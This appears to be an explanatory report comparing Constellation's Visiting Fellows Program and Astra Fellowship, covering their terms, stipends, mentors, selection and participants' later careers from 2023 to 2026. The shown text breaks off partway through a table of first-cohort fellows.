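# Constellation's Visiting Fellows Program and Astra Fellowship compared

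## The joint announcement of October 2023 and the first cohorts

Constellation, now named Constellation Institute, is a nonprofit research center in Berkeley, California, for people who work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. In October 2023, it jointly announced two programs for people from outside the organization, and it ran both for the first time that winter. In the Visiting Researcher Program, later renamed Visiting Fellows, researchers continue their own work at Constellation's office alongside others in the field. In the Astra Fellowship, or Astra, most fellows do a research project under a senior mentor.

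In 2023 Constellation was mainly a shared office. That June Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended a $3 million grant for the space. According to Open Philanthropy's *Constellation — Coworking Space*, people from roughly 20 organizations worked there, including some Open Philanthropy staff, and Constellation was a project of Redwood Research, a Berkeley nonprofit that does technical research on AI safety. By the time of a later $3.2 million grant for general support, Open Philanthropy was calling Constellation an independent research center.

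Constellation had also helped run MLAB, the ML for Alignment Bootcamp, which taught machine learning to people who wanted to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley* (Buck and Nadeau, 2022) reported that the first bootcamp, in January 2022, had 28 participants. Redwood's next program, REMIX, followed in the winter of 2022–23. *Apply to the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX)* (Nadeau, Xander123 and colleagues, 2022) sought people to work in parallel on mechanistic interpretability, which means explaining what a model does by the computations inside it. Participants would test their explanations with causal scrubbing, a method Redwood had developed. MLAB had a curriculum and REMIX had one research agenda, which Redwood chose, but the two programs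 of 2023 had neither.

### What the announcement offered

The announcement appeared on 26 October 2023 on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. Its authors were AF, billz and colleagues (2023), in *Apply to the Constellation Visiting Researcher Program and Astra Fellowship*; the first two are user names, and the colleagues were Alexandra Bates and Nate Thomas, who had also signed the call for REMIX. They set out these terms:

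| | Visiting program | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Planned size | Around 20 researchers | Around 20 people |
| Dates | 8 January to 1 March 2024 | 8 January to 1 April 2024 |
| Length | Just under eight weeks | Twelve weeks |
| Work | Participants' own research, continued in Berkeley | Research with an experienced advisor |
| Housing and travel | Yes | Yes |
| Stipend | None mentioned | Yes, amount not given |

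The two programs had the same office, starting day, planned number of participants and housing, but they differed in the work. Visitors were to arrive with research already under way, and Constellation offered them chances to meet leading researchers, exchange ideas and find collaborators. Astra fellows would have the same opportunities and an advisor as well. The difference in stipends is consistent with this, since someone continuing existing research may well have a salary or grant already, though AF and colleagues did not give that as the reason.

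Visits were meant to be shorter than fellowships, but both programs had flexible start and end dates, so a visitor who stayed on and a fellow who left early could have spent about the same time in Berkeley. Constellation later made the visits much longer.

The EA Forum version of *Apply to the Constellation Visiting Researcher Program and Astra Fellowship* gives 17 November as the application deadline for both programs, while the version on the forum LessWrong gives 10 November. The announcement encouraged people who were unsure of their fit to apply anyway.

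As evidence that this kind of program works, AF and colleagues noted that more than 15 participants in earlier programs were by then working in AI safety, at organizations including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Redwood. They did not give the total number of participants, of whom the first MLAB alone had 28, so the success rate cannot be calculated.

### Pay and working life in the first Astra cohort

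AI Safety Support, an Australian charity, paid the Astra stipend. Constellation recommended the people it had accepted, and the charity gave them grants of $15,000 for ten weeks of independent research. These details come from a block of text about Astra from late 2023 that was still at the foot of Constellation's *Visiting Fellows*, a web page for applicants to the visiting program's autumn 2025 cohort. The $15,000 was therefore for Astra's first cohort and was never offered to visitors.

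Another account of the pay differs slightly from Constellation's. MATS, a separate mentored research program in Berkeley, set its stipend that winter at $30 an hour, or $4,800 a month, which also came from AI Safety Support. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (utilistrutil, Rocket and colleagues, 2024) says that Constellation then chose the same rate for participants in its winter programs. At 40 hours a week, Astra's $15,000 stipend comes to $37.50 an hour over ten weeks, or $31.25 over the twelve weeks the program was meant to last, which is close to the MATS rate. The retrospective also refers to "programs", in the plural, although AF and colleagues had promised a stipend only to Astra fellows. Constellation's own text is the better guide on both points because it was addressed to the people who would get the money.

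The money came at least partly from Open Philanthropy, which also paid for the office. It recommended $617,000 to AI Safety Support for participants in Astra, whose projects it expected to take two to three months. The size of the cohort cannot be worked out from this sum. It would pay for 41 grants of $15,000, about twice the number of fellows that Constellation had planned for, but Open Philanthropy changed the amount in July 2024, three months after the program was due to end, and did not break it down. Some of it may have gone to longer projects or to AI Safety Support's costs.

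Constellation does not appear to have published the size of either cohort. It later reported the share of Astra's first fellows who had gone on to work in AI safety, but not how many people that share represented. The figure of "around 20" for each program is the size planned in October 2023 and may differ from the number who took part.

Most of what is known about the fellows' working life comes from the same leftover text. Applicants would hear within a week whether they had reached the second round, and Constellation expected to make final decisions by 1 December 2023. Successful applicants then had a little over five weeks to arrange a move to Berkeley, where they had housing, local transport, and lunch and dinner every day. The program was to include regular talks by senior researchers, social events with people who worked at Constellation, and chances to get feedback on research. Fellows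 who wanted to go through the MLAB curriculum before the start might get tutorial help.

Constellation let advisors choose when and how to interact with their fellows and set no minimum number of meetings, though most advisors would often be working in the same office as the fellows. A fellow's experience must have depended heavily on their advisor and how often that advisor was around.

### The advisors, and the comparison with MATS

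AF and colleagues named no advisors in the announcement. Several names came up in the comments after a reader, Jay Bailey, asked how to choose between Astra and MATS.

MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) pairs people entering AI safety research with experienced mentors, much as Astra does. Its fifth cohort began in Berkeley on 8 January 2024, the same day as Astra. MATS was larger and more established than Astra. According to utilistrutil and colleagues, its main program had 63 scholars, chosen from 429 applicants, and ended on 15 March.

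Bates answered Bailey for Constellation. In her opinion the main differences were the advisors and the location: Astra fellows would be in the Constellation office, where they could talk to the researchers who regularly worked there. Ryan Kidd, who answered for MATS, went into more detail. Four people, he wrote, were mentoring in both programs:

- Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research
- Ethan Perez and Evan Hubinger, both of Anthropic
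- Owain Evans, a researcher who studies honesty in language models

Kidd also listed the subjects for which he thought Astra "an obviously better choice". One was AI governance, the laws, policies and institutions that might control AI. MATS had no governance mentors that winter, while Astra had Daniel Kokotajlo and Richard Ngo, both then at OpenAI. Another was what Open Philanthropy calls worldview investigations, research into large questions such as when transformative AI might arrive, where Astra had Ajeya Cotra, Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden. Astra was also working with ARC Evals, now called METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and with Rob Long on the ethics of AI.

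Kidd claimed that MATS had a wider range of research agendas, an experienced support staff, a large alumni network and a four-month extension for scholars who wanted to continue. He was speaking for his own program, so a reader might discount these claims a little. His advice on where Astra was stronger deserves more trust, since he was sending applicants to a competitor.

The overlap between the programs seems to have shrunk before they began. Of the four people Kidd named, only Hubinger is among the 23 winter mentors whom utilistrutil and colleagues list in their retrospective. Shlegeris and Evans gave seminars to the MATS scholars, and Perez had tried out a new form of staff support with MATS the previous autumn. The retrospective does not explain the change. The two programs were drawing on the same small supply of people. When asked what they would otherwise have done that winter, some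 mentors said they would have mentored in a different program, possibly one of Constellation's, and one scholar's alternative to MATS was Astra.

They differed more in how closely they supervised the work. MATS mentors met their scholars at least once a week, and the median scholar's mentor spent two hours a week communicating with them. The program also employed research managers, who regularly checked in with scholars about their progress and obstacles and, if the scholar agreed, passed on what they learned to the mentor. Of the scholars who answered the final survey, 92% had met with a research manager at least once. The terms Constellation published for Astra's first cohort include no such role.

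In testimonials on Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*, a few of the first fellows say whom they worked with. Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean worked with Kokotajlo, and together they began the scenario that later became *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of how advanced AI might develop. Aryan Bhatt worked closely with Shlegeris, and Michael Chen with METR. These accounts confirm that some of the pairings discussed in the comments went ahead. But Constellation chose the testimonials to attract applicants, so they are no guide to how the average fellow fared under a system that left so much to the advisor.

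Less is on record about the first visitors, though utilistrutil and colleagues mention both groups in passing. MATS scholars went to a dinner at Constellation that winter and rated it about a point higher than the one held for the previous cohort. The organizers thought the presence of Astra participants and visiting researchers might have helped. Elsewhere, utilistrutil and colleagues call both of Constellation's programs "research upskilling programs", which fits Astra well enough but is a strange description of a program for people who were continuing their own research. The shared label suggests that even close neighbors did not distinguish much between the two.

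### The complaint about the range of advisors

The discussion on LessWrong was more critical. The user Chipmonk asked whether Constellation would add more advisors, because the existing ones covered a narrower range of areas than expected. The organizers replied that they might add a few over the following weeks and that some advisors had chosen not to appear on the website. They also asked which areas people wanted to see more of.

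A second commenter made the complaint more sharply, saying that most of the listed advisors either worked on interpretability and on evaluations and demonstrations of what models can do, or thought about alignment much as Paul Christiano did. Christiano, who ran the Alignment Research Center and sat on Redwood's board, was one of the most influential people in the field. The commenter said the list lacked, for example, agent foundations, the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions, and suggested John Wentworth, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski as possible advisors. It also lacked David Dalrymple's work on formal world-models. Dalrymple, known as davidad, wants to prove that an AI system is safe within a precise mathematical description of its surroundings. Chipmonk agreed, and asked for agent foundations especially.

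The critic also acknowledged not entirely sharing the belief, having noticed advisors interested in s-risks, the risks of suffering on a vast scale. The critic conceded, too, that there were very few researchers of the missing kind and that they might not have been able to advise anyone.

Judging by the names in Kidd's comments, the complaint was partly right. The list covered governance, forecasting and ethics, so it was broader than the critic suggested, but nobody on it was known mainly for agent foundations. At least one such researcher was available, since davidad mentored for MATS that same winter, when agent foundations was among its ten research agendas. Constellation's organizers did not say how they had chosen advisors. They may have asked him or others and been turned down, or they may have preferred people who already worked in or near the Constellation office. MATS was also unbalanced,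 despite its longer list of agendas. Interpretability was the subject of 52% of its scholars' final presentations, and its organizers planned to reduce that share in later cohorts.

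## 2024 and 2025: the visiting program continues without Astra

Astra's first cohort was due to finish on 1 April 2024, and Constellation did not start another until 5 January 2026, about 21 months later. The visiting program carried on in the meantime. Constellation renamed it Visiting Fellows, lengthened the visits from just under eight weeks to between three and six months, and began admitting a new cohort every quarter.

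### Longer visits and more visitors

The new name and arrangements were in place by 20 August 2024, when one applicant posted a draft online titled *Constellation Visiting Fellow Application*. The applicant could choose three or six months and start with the fall cohort on 7 October or the winter cohort in January.

Constellation may have lengthened the visits for the same reason it ran an office. Its *Programs Team Manager*, a job advertisement from April 2025, argued that a place open all year lets relationships and conversations develop over time in a way that a conference cannot. The same argument favors long visits over short ones, though Constellation did not apply it to visit length.

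The program had also grown. According to the same advertisement, Visiting Fellows brought more than 100 researchers from around the world to Constellation for three months or more in 2024. Constellation had originally planned for about 20 people that winter. It did not break the 2024 figure down, but the first visits were supposed to last less than two months, so most of the 100 probably came later in the year and in larger groups.

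These are the cohorts of both programs with known starting dates. Since a new group of visitors came each quarter, there must have been others.

| Start | Program | Application deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 8 January 2024 | Both, first cohorts | November 2023 |
| 7 October 2024 | Visiting program | — |
| January 2025 | Visiting program | — |
| September 2025 | Visiting program | 13 June 2025 |
| December 2025 | Visiting program | 6 October 2025 |
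| 5 January 2026 | Astra, second cohort | 26 September 2025 |

### What the 2025 calls offered

On 16 May 2025 Constellation invited applications for the September cohort in a LessWrong post, *Apply to Visiting Fellows at Constellation, due June 13*. It offered to cover travel, housing, meals and office space. Constellation wanted people who worked full-time on one of its focus areas and had not spent much time in its office, and it hoped to make visiting easier for those outside the San Francisco Bay Area. The focus areas included technical safety, governance, forecasting and moral patienthood, the question of which beings have interests that matter morally.

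Constellation described the visiting program as a chance to work from its office, "as opposed to a mentorship program or a job". The ideal applicant would already have funding, and either a mentor for the project or enough experience to direct most of the work alone. So a visitor could be quite junior if someone outside the program supervised them. Astra, by contrast, had supplied the mentor and arranged the funding.

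A doctoral student with a grant and a supervisor would fit that description. The University of Southern California (USC) Department of Computer Science (2025) passed Constellation's call on to its PhD students in a newsletter item, *Berkeley AI Fellowship Opportunity*. In that version, Constellation invited "researchers, engineers, entrepreneurs, and other professionals", so it was not looking only for academics.

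Constellation presented conversation as the main reason to visit. In the LessWrong call, it described people mentioning their work over lunch, getting an idea or an offer of help, and soon working on something together. Visitors could also drop by a colleague's office to ask for an opinion. This account of how a shared office helps research is believable but hard to test, and the call gave no figures on how many collaborations had begun that way. One former visitor, Erik Jenner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, offers some support in a testimonial on Constellation's *Programs* page. Jenner recalls learning about ideas there that later became highly influential in the field and in Jenner's own work.

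The next deadline, 6 October 2025, was for the winter cohort. *Visiting Fellow*, a listing on an effective altruism opportunities board, gives the cohort's dates as December to February. A second listing, also titled *Visiting Fellow*, gives the terms. Fellows would get no direct compensation, though Constellation might help them find funding, and they had to attend at least three days a week. People from any country could apply, and those who could not come in person could express interest in a workshop instead. An AI system wrote this second listing, which is a reason for caution, but the program's current page, Constellation's *Visiting Fellowship*, has the same terms on pay and attendance.

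Constellation had called the program "funded" from the start, but the word referred to the costs of the visit, so the lack of pay is easy to miss. Free housing and two meals a day would help a lot if a visitor's salary continued, but someone with no income and rent to pay at home might not have been able to come.

### The 2024 fellows and their work

Constellation introduced five of its 2024 fellows on the program page for the fall 2025 cohort. It did not say which cohorts they were in, so some may have come in the first winter, under the program's old name.

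Two of the five helped to lead organizations. Jaime Sevilla directed Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in machine learning and models where they might lead. Sarah Schwettmann was a research scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where she worked on automating interpretability, and a co-founder of Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that builds open tools for understanding AI systems. Constellation did not describe a separate project for either visit. People in such positions had plenty of their own work to bring, and a program built around a mentor would have suited them badly.

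Alex Mallen, a member of the interpretability team at the AI research group EleutherAI, came with a more specific project, studying how to draw out what a capable AI system knows when human oversight is scarce or unreliable. Mallen later took a job at Redwood Research. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) closely fits that description. It examines how best to spend a limited budget on labels, the answers a model learns from during training. Its example is a model that has to judge whether software has security holes. Expert labels would be accurate but very expensive, while cheap labels would often be wrong.

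Mallen and Belrose used a small language model to produce the cheap labels, then trained a larger model on those labels first and accurate ones second. They assumed that an accurate label cost $1 and a cheap one 10 cents. Buying only cheap labels worked best with budgets of $64 or less, while buying only accurate ones worked best at $1,024 or more. At $256 and $512, a mixture did better than either kind alone. Putting a few worked examples in the model's prompt could also raise accuracy by up to five percentage points at no extra labeling cost. The tasks were standard language tests with known correct answers, so the experiment was a stand-in for the harder cases that motivated it.

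The other two fellows worked on law and governance. Aishwarya Saxena, a lawyer with expertise in international, nuclear, energy and environmental law, studied how liability and insurance could encourage developers of large language models to behave responsibly. Developers have a financial reason to take care if they must pay for the harm their products cause, or if insurers charge more for riskier products. Saxena had completed a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley's law school and co-founded the Vista Institute for AI Policy, which tries to develop AI law and policy as an academic field.

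Alan Chan was a research fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI and a doctoral student at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. AI agents are systems that plan and carry out actions, such as buying goods online, and Chan's project was to outline infrastructure that could make them more reliable and trustworthy. The result appears to have been a January 2025 paper by Chan, Wei and colleagues, *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. The paper argued that changing how agents behave, for instance through training, would not be enough, and that societies would also need shared systems outside the agents, much as road safety depends on traffic lights as well as driving lessons.

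Chan and colleagues gave this infrastructure three jobs:

- linking an agent's actions to the person or company responsible for them, as a license plate links a car to its owner
- shaping how agents deal with people and with one another, for example through a layer that lets a human step in
- detecting and repairing harm, through incident reports and ways to undo what an agent has done

They acknowledged that some of these ideas would work only if many people adopted them. An identity system for agents, for example, is useless if nobody else recognizes the identities, though a way to undo mistakes helps even a single company. Their subject was also close to Saxena's, since a court or an insurer can hardly assign the cost of an agent's mistake without knowing who was behind the agent. Constellation did not report whether the two fellows worked together or their visits overlapped.

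Constellation picked these five from more than 100 visitors, probably with applicants in mind, so they show the program's range better than they show its typical visitor. The two papers also show how hard it is to measure what a visit contributed. Mallen and Belrose gave EleutherAI as their affiliation, and the paper on agents lists eight authors from six institutions, none of which is Constellation. The visitors' research belonged to projects based elsewhere, and some of it might have been much the same without a stay in Berkeley.

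### The Constellation Residency

The Constellation Residency paid people who directed their own work. An older version of Constellation's *Programs* described it as a year-long salaried position for experienced people. Residents had the same freedom as visiting fellows but stayed at least twice as long and did not need their own funding.

The Residency and Visiting Fellows were similar enough that the first two questions in Constellation's FAQ for visitors were how they differed and whether a person could apply to both. In *Research Program Manager*, a job advertisement from about August 2025, Constellation distinguished them differently, saying that the Residency supported individual researchers and Visiting Fellows supported cohorts of them.

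Neither program replaced Astra. The Residency paid a salary but was for experienced people, and less experienced visitors needed a mentor from elsewhere. Someone new to the field, with no income or supervisor, would have had little chance of getting into either.

Constellation no longer lists the Residency among its programs. It does list the Generator Residency, a three-month program for AI safety generalists that has little in common with the Residency except the name. Constellation still tells prospective visitors that it may arrange "a paid residency" if funding is a barrier.

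### Why Astra stopped for so long

During the gap, Constellation treated Astra as finished. An older version of its programs page listed the fellowship under "Past programs". The April 2025 advertisement did not mention it, and the August 2025 advertisement described it as something Constellation had done "previously". Constellation cited the earlier MLAB bootcamp as an example of a program with a specific goal. MLAB had trained 75 people, over 20% of whom had gone on to full-time AI safety roles. That makes more than 15 people, the same number Constellation gave in 2023 for all its earlier programs together, so most of those early successes probably came from MLAB.

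On 28 August 2025, Constellation opened applications for a new Astra cohort. A few days later, the USC Department of Computer Science passed on another notice, *Berkeley Constellation Astra Fellowship Opportunity*, in which Constellation announced "the second Astra Fellowship", so there had been no cohort in between.

Constellation does not appear to have publicly explained the gap between Astra cohorts. Disappointment with the first cohort is an unlikely reason, because Constellation later used that cohort's results to advertise the second. Its work on other organizations' mentored research programs may have taken up the staff time that another Astra cohort would have needed, or made one seem less urgent. By August 2025, Constellation was supporting MATS, Astra's competitor in 2023, and hosting the Anthropic Fellows Program, a research fellowship run with the AI company Anthropic.

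The August advertisement is also some evidence that a shortage of staff may have kept Astra from running. Constellation wrote that the field had more good project ideas, talented people and experts willing to give feedback than it could use, because it lacked the infrastructure to support the projects. Constellation wanted managers to design research programs, supervise junior researchers and keep projects moving. Astra's first terms had left supervision to the advisors. If Constellation had decided that fellows needed more support, it would have had to find the staff before bringing the program back. But it did not connect the hiring with Astra's absence, and it was advertising for these managers at about the time it reopened the fellowship.

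Astra's new deadline, 26 September, was ten days before the deadline for winter visits. For the first time since November 2023, people could compare the two programs in the same application season. Both now lasted three to six months, so applicants could no longer choose between them by length.

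## The two programs in 2026: terms, mentors and applicants

Astra returned on 5 January 2026, when its second cohort began three months of work in Berkeley. A third cohort started on 14 September 2026 and will finish on 5 February 2027.

The two cohorts are easy to confuse. In late November 2026, a Constellation web page describing a five-month program still showed the second cohort's timetable. Granted AI, a grants database, copied the page in the spring and gave 6 November as the acceptance date for a program that starts on 14 September. The November date is from the second cohort's timetable in 2025.

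| | Second cohort | Third cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Application deadline | 26 September 2025 | 3 May 2026 |
| Start | 5 January 2026 | 14 September 2026 |
| End | 31 March 2026, or end of June with an extension | 5 February 2027 |
| Subjects | Five research areas | Two streams |
| Stipend in the call | "Competitive", no figure | $8,400 a month |

The five areas in Constellation's call for the second cohort were empirical research, policy and governance, strategy, security, and field-building (building the infrastructure that helps AI safety grow as a field). According to *Constellation Astra Fellowship 2026* (2025), a summary on the listings site Opportunities for Youth, fellows would spend two weeks hearing project ideas from mentors and planning their own work, then do research until about week 12. After that they would publish or present their results and look for jobs, and "high-performing"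 fellows might get up to three more months.

For the third cohort, which started in September, Constellation replaced the five areas with two streams, one for empirical research and one for strategy and governance. It also set a fixed term of nearly five months, whereas fellows who started in January were guaranteed only three, with a possible extension. The longer guaranteed term makes it safer to take on a slow project.

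### Money and supervision in Astra

Fellows in both streams now get $8,400 a month, or $42,000 if Constellation pays for five full months. Those in the empirical stream can also spend up to $15,000 a month on compute (the processing power for training and running AI models), which could total $75,000 over five months. Strategy fellows instead get $2,000 for workshops and conferences, according to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream*.

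Supervision is much closer than in the first cohort, when Constellation let advisors decide how often to see their fellows. Fellows now have separate weekly meetings with their mentor and a research manager.

Constellation lists seven research managers on its staff page, and their backgrounds are quite different from the mentors'. One was a chief of staff at Tesla, another led organizations that worked on nuclear risk, and a third studied medicine. Others have done research on AI governance or managed research at similar fellowships. The same team also supports the fellowships that Anthropic and OpenAI run with Constellation.

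Constellation helps fellows find full-time work after the fellowship. For those who would rather start an organization, it offers advice on operations, hiring, communications and fundraising. It expects many fellows to join organizations taking part in Astra, so the fellowship is partly a long job trial for both sides.

The work is full-time and normally in Berkeley. Fellows who live in the United Kingdom can work from the London Initiative for Safe AI, a research center. Constellation will consider remote work in rare cases.

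### How Constellation chooses Astra fellows

Applicants to the empirical stream go through four stages, which Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* sets out:

1. a screening of the application
2. a coding test and a check of references
3. work tests, which are sample tasks
4. an interview

In the EA Forum post *Astra Fellowship apply by May 3rd*, bruce invited questions about the program. The only reply came from an applicant who had taken the coding test and asked whether anyone had heard back.

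Selection for the strategy and governance stream has three stages: an initial screening, tests specific to a mentor, and an interview. In the second stage, the mentor may set a task or ask for writing samples, while Constellation checks references. The result therefore depends heavily on the mentor, and a candidate with strong technical skills could presumably fail because the mentor wanted a policy background.

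Both streams require at least two references, and Constellation encourages applicants to include someone from its network. This probably helps it judge applicants quickly, but it also gives an advantage to those who already know someone in the field.

### Who the mentors are

Constellation lists 45 mentors, 11 for empirical research and 34 for strategy and governance. Many come from two organizations with old ties to Constellation. Five of the empirical mentors are from Redwood Research, which once ran Constellation as a project, and 13 of the strategy mentors are from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

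Of the other six empirical mentors, two are from Truthful AI (where Owain Evans now works), two are from OpenAI, one is from Anthropic, and one is from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. On the strategy side, five mentors are from the Safe AI Forum and four are from the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*. Three more are from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and two are from the research institute RAND. A few mentors are former Astra fellows.

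Having so many grantmakers as mentors is attractive to someone who hopes to start an organization, because grantmakers know what a funder looks for. But a fellow may find it hard to disagree with a mentor whose employer could later decide whether to fund the fellow's work.

Constellation's strategy call names Forethought as one of the mentor organizations, but nobody on the list has that affiliation, and Constellation does not explain why. In 2023 some advisors chose not to appear on its website, and the same may have happened again.

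The range of subjects is still open to some of the criticism that commenters made in 2023. Constellation gives four examples of work in the empirical stream:

- alignment
- AI control, which means preventing harm from a system even if it has bad goals
- evaluations of what models can do
- scalable oversight, ways of supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily check themselves

Agent foundations, the subject those commenters most wanted, is not among them, but the strategy stream is much larger than the handful of governance and forecasting advisors Ryan Kidd named in 2023.

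### Mentors from AI companies

Three of the empirical mentors take part through their own companies' safety fellowships, which those companies run with Constellation. They are Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang of OpenAI, and Joe Benton of Anthropic.

*Introducing the OpenAI Safety Fellowship* (OpenAI, 2026) announced a similar program with the same deadline, start date and end date as Astra's third cohort. Fellows work with OpenAI mentors, either remotely or at Constellation, and must produce something substantial by the end, such as a paper or a dataset. They get a stipend and help with computing costs but no access to OpenAI's internal systems.

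Constellation handles applications and interviews for Anthropic's fellows program and runs the Berkeley workspace its fellows use. Anthropic does not sponsor visas for its fellows, but Constellation supports some visas for Astra fellows. Constellation does not say whether a fellow who works with Benton counts as an Astra fellow, an Anthropic fellow or both, so applicants from abroad would benefit from asking.

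The companies' role in Astra seems to have changed between the second and third cohorts. Opportunities for Youth listed several Anthropic mentors for the second cohort, along with Stephen McAleer of OpenAI and Scott Emmons of Google DeepMind, and did not mention any company fellowship. The third cohort's list has only three company mentors, all of whom come through a company fellowship, and none of whom are from Google DeepMind.

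In October 2026, less than four weeks into the third cohort, OpenAI said it had fired two of the three, Korbak and Wang, along with another safety researcher, Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives both sides. OpenAI accused the fired researchers of a "breach of trust" and said they had broken its policies on sensitive information. The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident. OpenAI denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out.

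Constellation listed Korbak and Wang as mentors under OpenAI in June and had not changed its list of mentors by late November. That is weak evidence that they are still mentoring, since the same page also still had the previous year's timetable. Their part in Astra depended on OpenAI's fellowship, so they probably lost it with their jobs unless someone made another arrangement. Neither Constellation nor OpenAI appears to have said publicly what happened to any fellows Korbak and Wang had. OpenAI's fellows never had access to its internal systems, so a new mentor could at least have taken over a project without much technical trouble.

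### The visiting program beside Astra

The visiting program changed little in 2026. Visitors still get no stipend. They choose their own hours and have no mandatory activities.

On its page for all its programs, Constellation calls the visits "lightly-structured". The current terms of the two programs compare as follows:

| | Visiting program | Astra, third cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Continue existing work and find collaborators | Do a research project and move into an AI safety job or start an organization |
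| Applicant | Already working full-time on AI safety | New or experienced, depending on the stream |
| Mentor | None provided | Weekly meetings, except on the independent route |
| Research manager | None mentioned | Weekly meetings |
| Pay | No stipend | $8,400 a month |
| Housing | Provided | Not mentioned |
| Length | Three to six months, with some flexibility | About five months |
| Time commitment | About three days a week in the office | Full-time |
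| Intake | Every quarter | January and September in 2026 |
| Selection | Application; stages unpublished | Four stages (empirical) or three (strategy and governance) |
| Cohort size | Unpublished | Unpublished |

The number of mentors is a poor guide to the size of Astra's cohort, because a mentor may take several fellows or none.

Astra is more flexible than the Visiting Fellows Program about location but less flexible about time. Visiting Fellows cannot take part remotely, but they can arrive late or leave early if they attend most of the program.

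### Has Astra's pay gone up?

Astra's first fellows got $15,000 for ten weeks, or $1,500 a week. The current stipend is $8,400 a month, or about $1,940 a week, which is 29% more before adjusting for inflation. If the first fellows stayed for the program's full twelve weeks on the same $15,000, they got $1,250 a week, and the increase is 55%.

These figures leave out rent. The first fellows had free housing, while Constellation lists shared meals but not housing in its terms for the third cohort. If fellows now have to pay for their own housing, rent may take up much of the raise. The old stipend works out at $6,500 a month over ten weeks or about $5,400 over twelve, so the new one is $1,900 to $3,000 a month higher. A fellow whose rent is above that range has less left over than the first fellows did, even before inflation.

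Rent also slightly narrows the gap between the programs, since a visitor who keeps their salary could easily end up better off than an Astra fellow.

### Three applicants

The visiting program is a good fit for a PhD student who is writing a thesis on AI safety and already has a grant to live on and a university supervisor. The student can keep the grant, the supervisor and the topic, and can choose a quarter that fits around their teaching. In Astra they would probably have to put the thesis aside for five months, because most fellows work on topics close to their mentor's research. That could still be worth it for a student who wanted to change subject or get to know a future employer. A student whose thesis was unrelated to AI safety would not meet the visiting program's requirement of full-time work in the field, so Astra would be the better option.

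Of the two programs, only Astra suits an experienced software engineer who has never worked on AI safety, because the visiting program is for people already in the field. Constellation says that Astra applicants don't need prior experience in AI safety and that many of its most impactful fellows came from adjacent fields. But it asks applicants to the empirical stream for strong Python skills and a basic knowledge of both machine learning and AI safety, and some mentors want advanced knowledge. For the strategy stream, it wants people with "strong familiarity with catastrophic risks from AI", which rules out most newcomers. The engineer would therefore do better to apply to the empirical stream, where their experience would at least help with the coding test, after doing some reading.

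Competition may also be severe. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a 2026 post on the EA Forum, groups the field's programs by how prepared applicants should be. It puts Astra in the top group for technical research, alongside MATS and the Anthropic and OpenAI fellowships, and above introductory courses and shorter mentored projects. The author chose the placements with an AI model's help and calls them "somewhat vibes based". Still, an engineer with no record in the field might have a better chance after a smaller project elsewhere. The post also praises Constellation's rejection letters for clearly explaining what Constellation looks for, so a failed application might be of some use.

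The distinction between the programs works less well for an experienced strategist who has a project in mind and does not want a mentor. In 2023 this person would have belonged in the visiting program. In 2026 they could also apply to Astra, where Constellation expects a small number of strategy fellows to take the independent route. It sets a "high bar" for them and wants the topic to be exceptionally important. Its examples include:

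- macrostrategy, which means working out the broad priorities for AI safety
- preventing a few people from gaining too much power
- exploring how the future could go especially well
- putting AI strategy into practice in governments or leading AI companies

On the independent route, the strategist would receive $8,400 a month and money for conferences. This is similar to the Constellation Residency, which once paid experienced people to direct their own work. They would presumably still meet a research manager every week, since the stream's standard terms include this. As a visiting fellow, they would have free housing, no weekly meetings and a wider choice of dates, and would not have to persuade Constellation that their topic was exceptional.

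For this applicant, the choice depends mainly on whether they already have funding. A strategist on leave from a think tank that still pays their salary has little reason to apply to Astra unless they want the supervision. One who has just left a job and has a month or two of savings would struggle to afford a visit and should apply to Astra.

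## Where participants went, and whether they moved between the programs

According to Constellation, over 80% of Astra's first cohort now work full-time in AI safety. If the cohort had the planned 20 members, that is at least 17 people, and each person accounts for five percentage points.

Constellation has worded the claim in different ways. In an August 2025 job listing, about 17 months after the cohort was due to finish, it wrote that over 80% had "transitioned to full-time roles at top AI safety organizations". In its 2026 call for the empirical stream, it wrote that they "are now working full-time in AI safety roles". Announcing the third cohort in April 2026, bruce wrote that 80%, rather than over 80%, had "landed" such roles after Astra.

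The difference matters because someone who joined a safety team in 2024 and left the field a year later made the transition but is not working in AI safety now. Yet the percentage stayed the same, and Constellation named the same seven employers, updating only the names of the American and British government institutes. Constellation may have reworded an old count instead of making a new one. It does not date the count or say what qualifies as an AI safety role, which is unclear at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, where some researchers work on safety and others on making models more capable.

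Even an exact count would not show how many fellows would have found these jobs anyway. Constellation chose people for their promise, and it has not published a comparison with, for example, strong applicants whom it narrowly rejected. Felix Binder, a first-cohort fellow, is now a research scientist at Meta. In the Future of Life Institute's profile *Felix Binder*, he says he had followed arguments about the risks of superintelligent AI since about 2015 and chose a PhD topic with safety in mind, so he might well have entered the field without Astra. But he told Constellation that "I likely would not be where I am today" without its community and the fellowship.

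The closest available comparison is the MLAB bootcamp, whose rate of over 20% was about a quarter of Astra's. But the two programs differed so much that the gap may be due as much to whom they admitted as to what they did for participants.

### Careers after Astra

Seven members of the first cohort are known by name, about a third of the planned number:

| Fellow | Work during Astra | Later work |
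|---|---|---|
| Eli Lifland | AI scenario with Daniel Kokotajlo | AI Futures Project |
| Romeo Dean | AI scenario with Daniel Kokotajlo | AI Futures Project |
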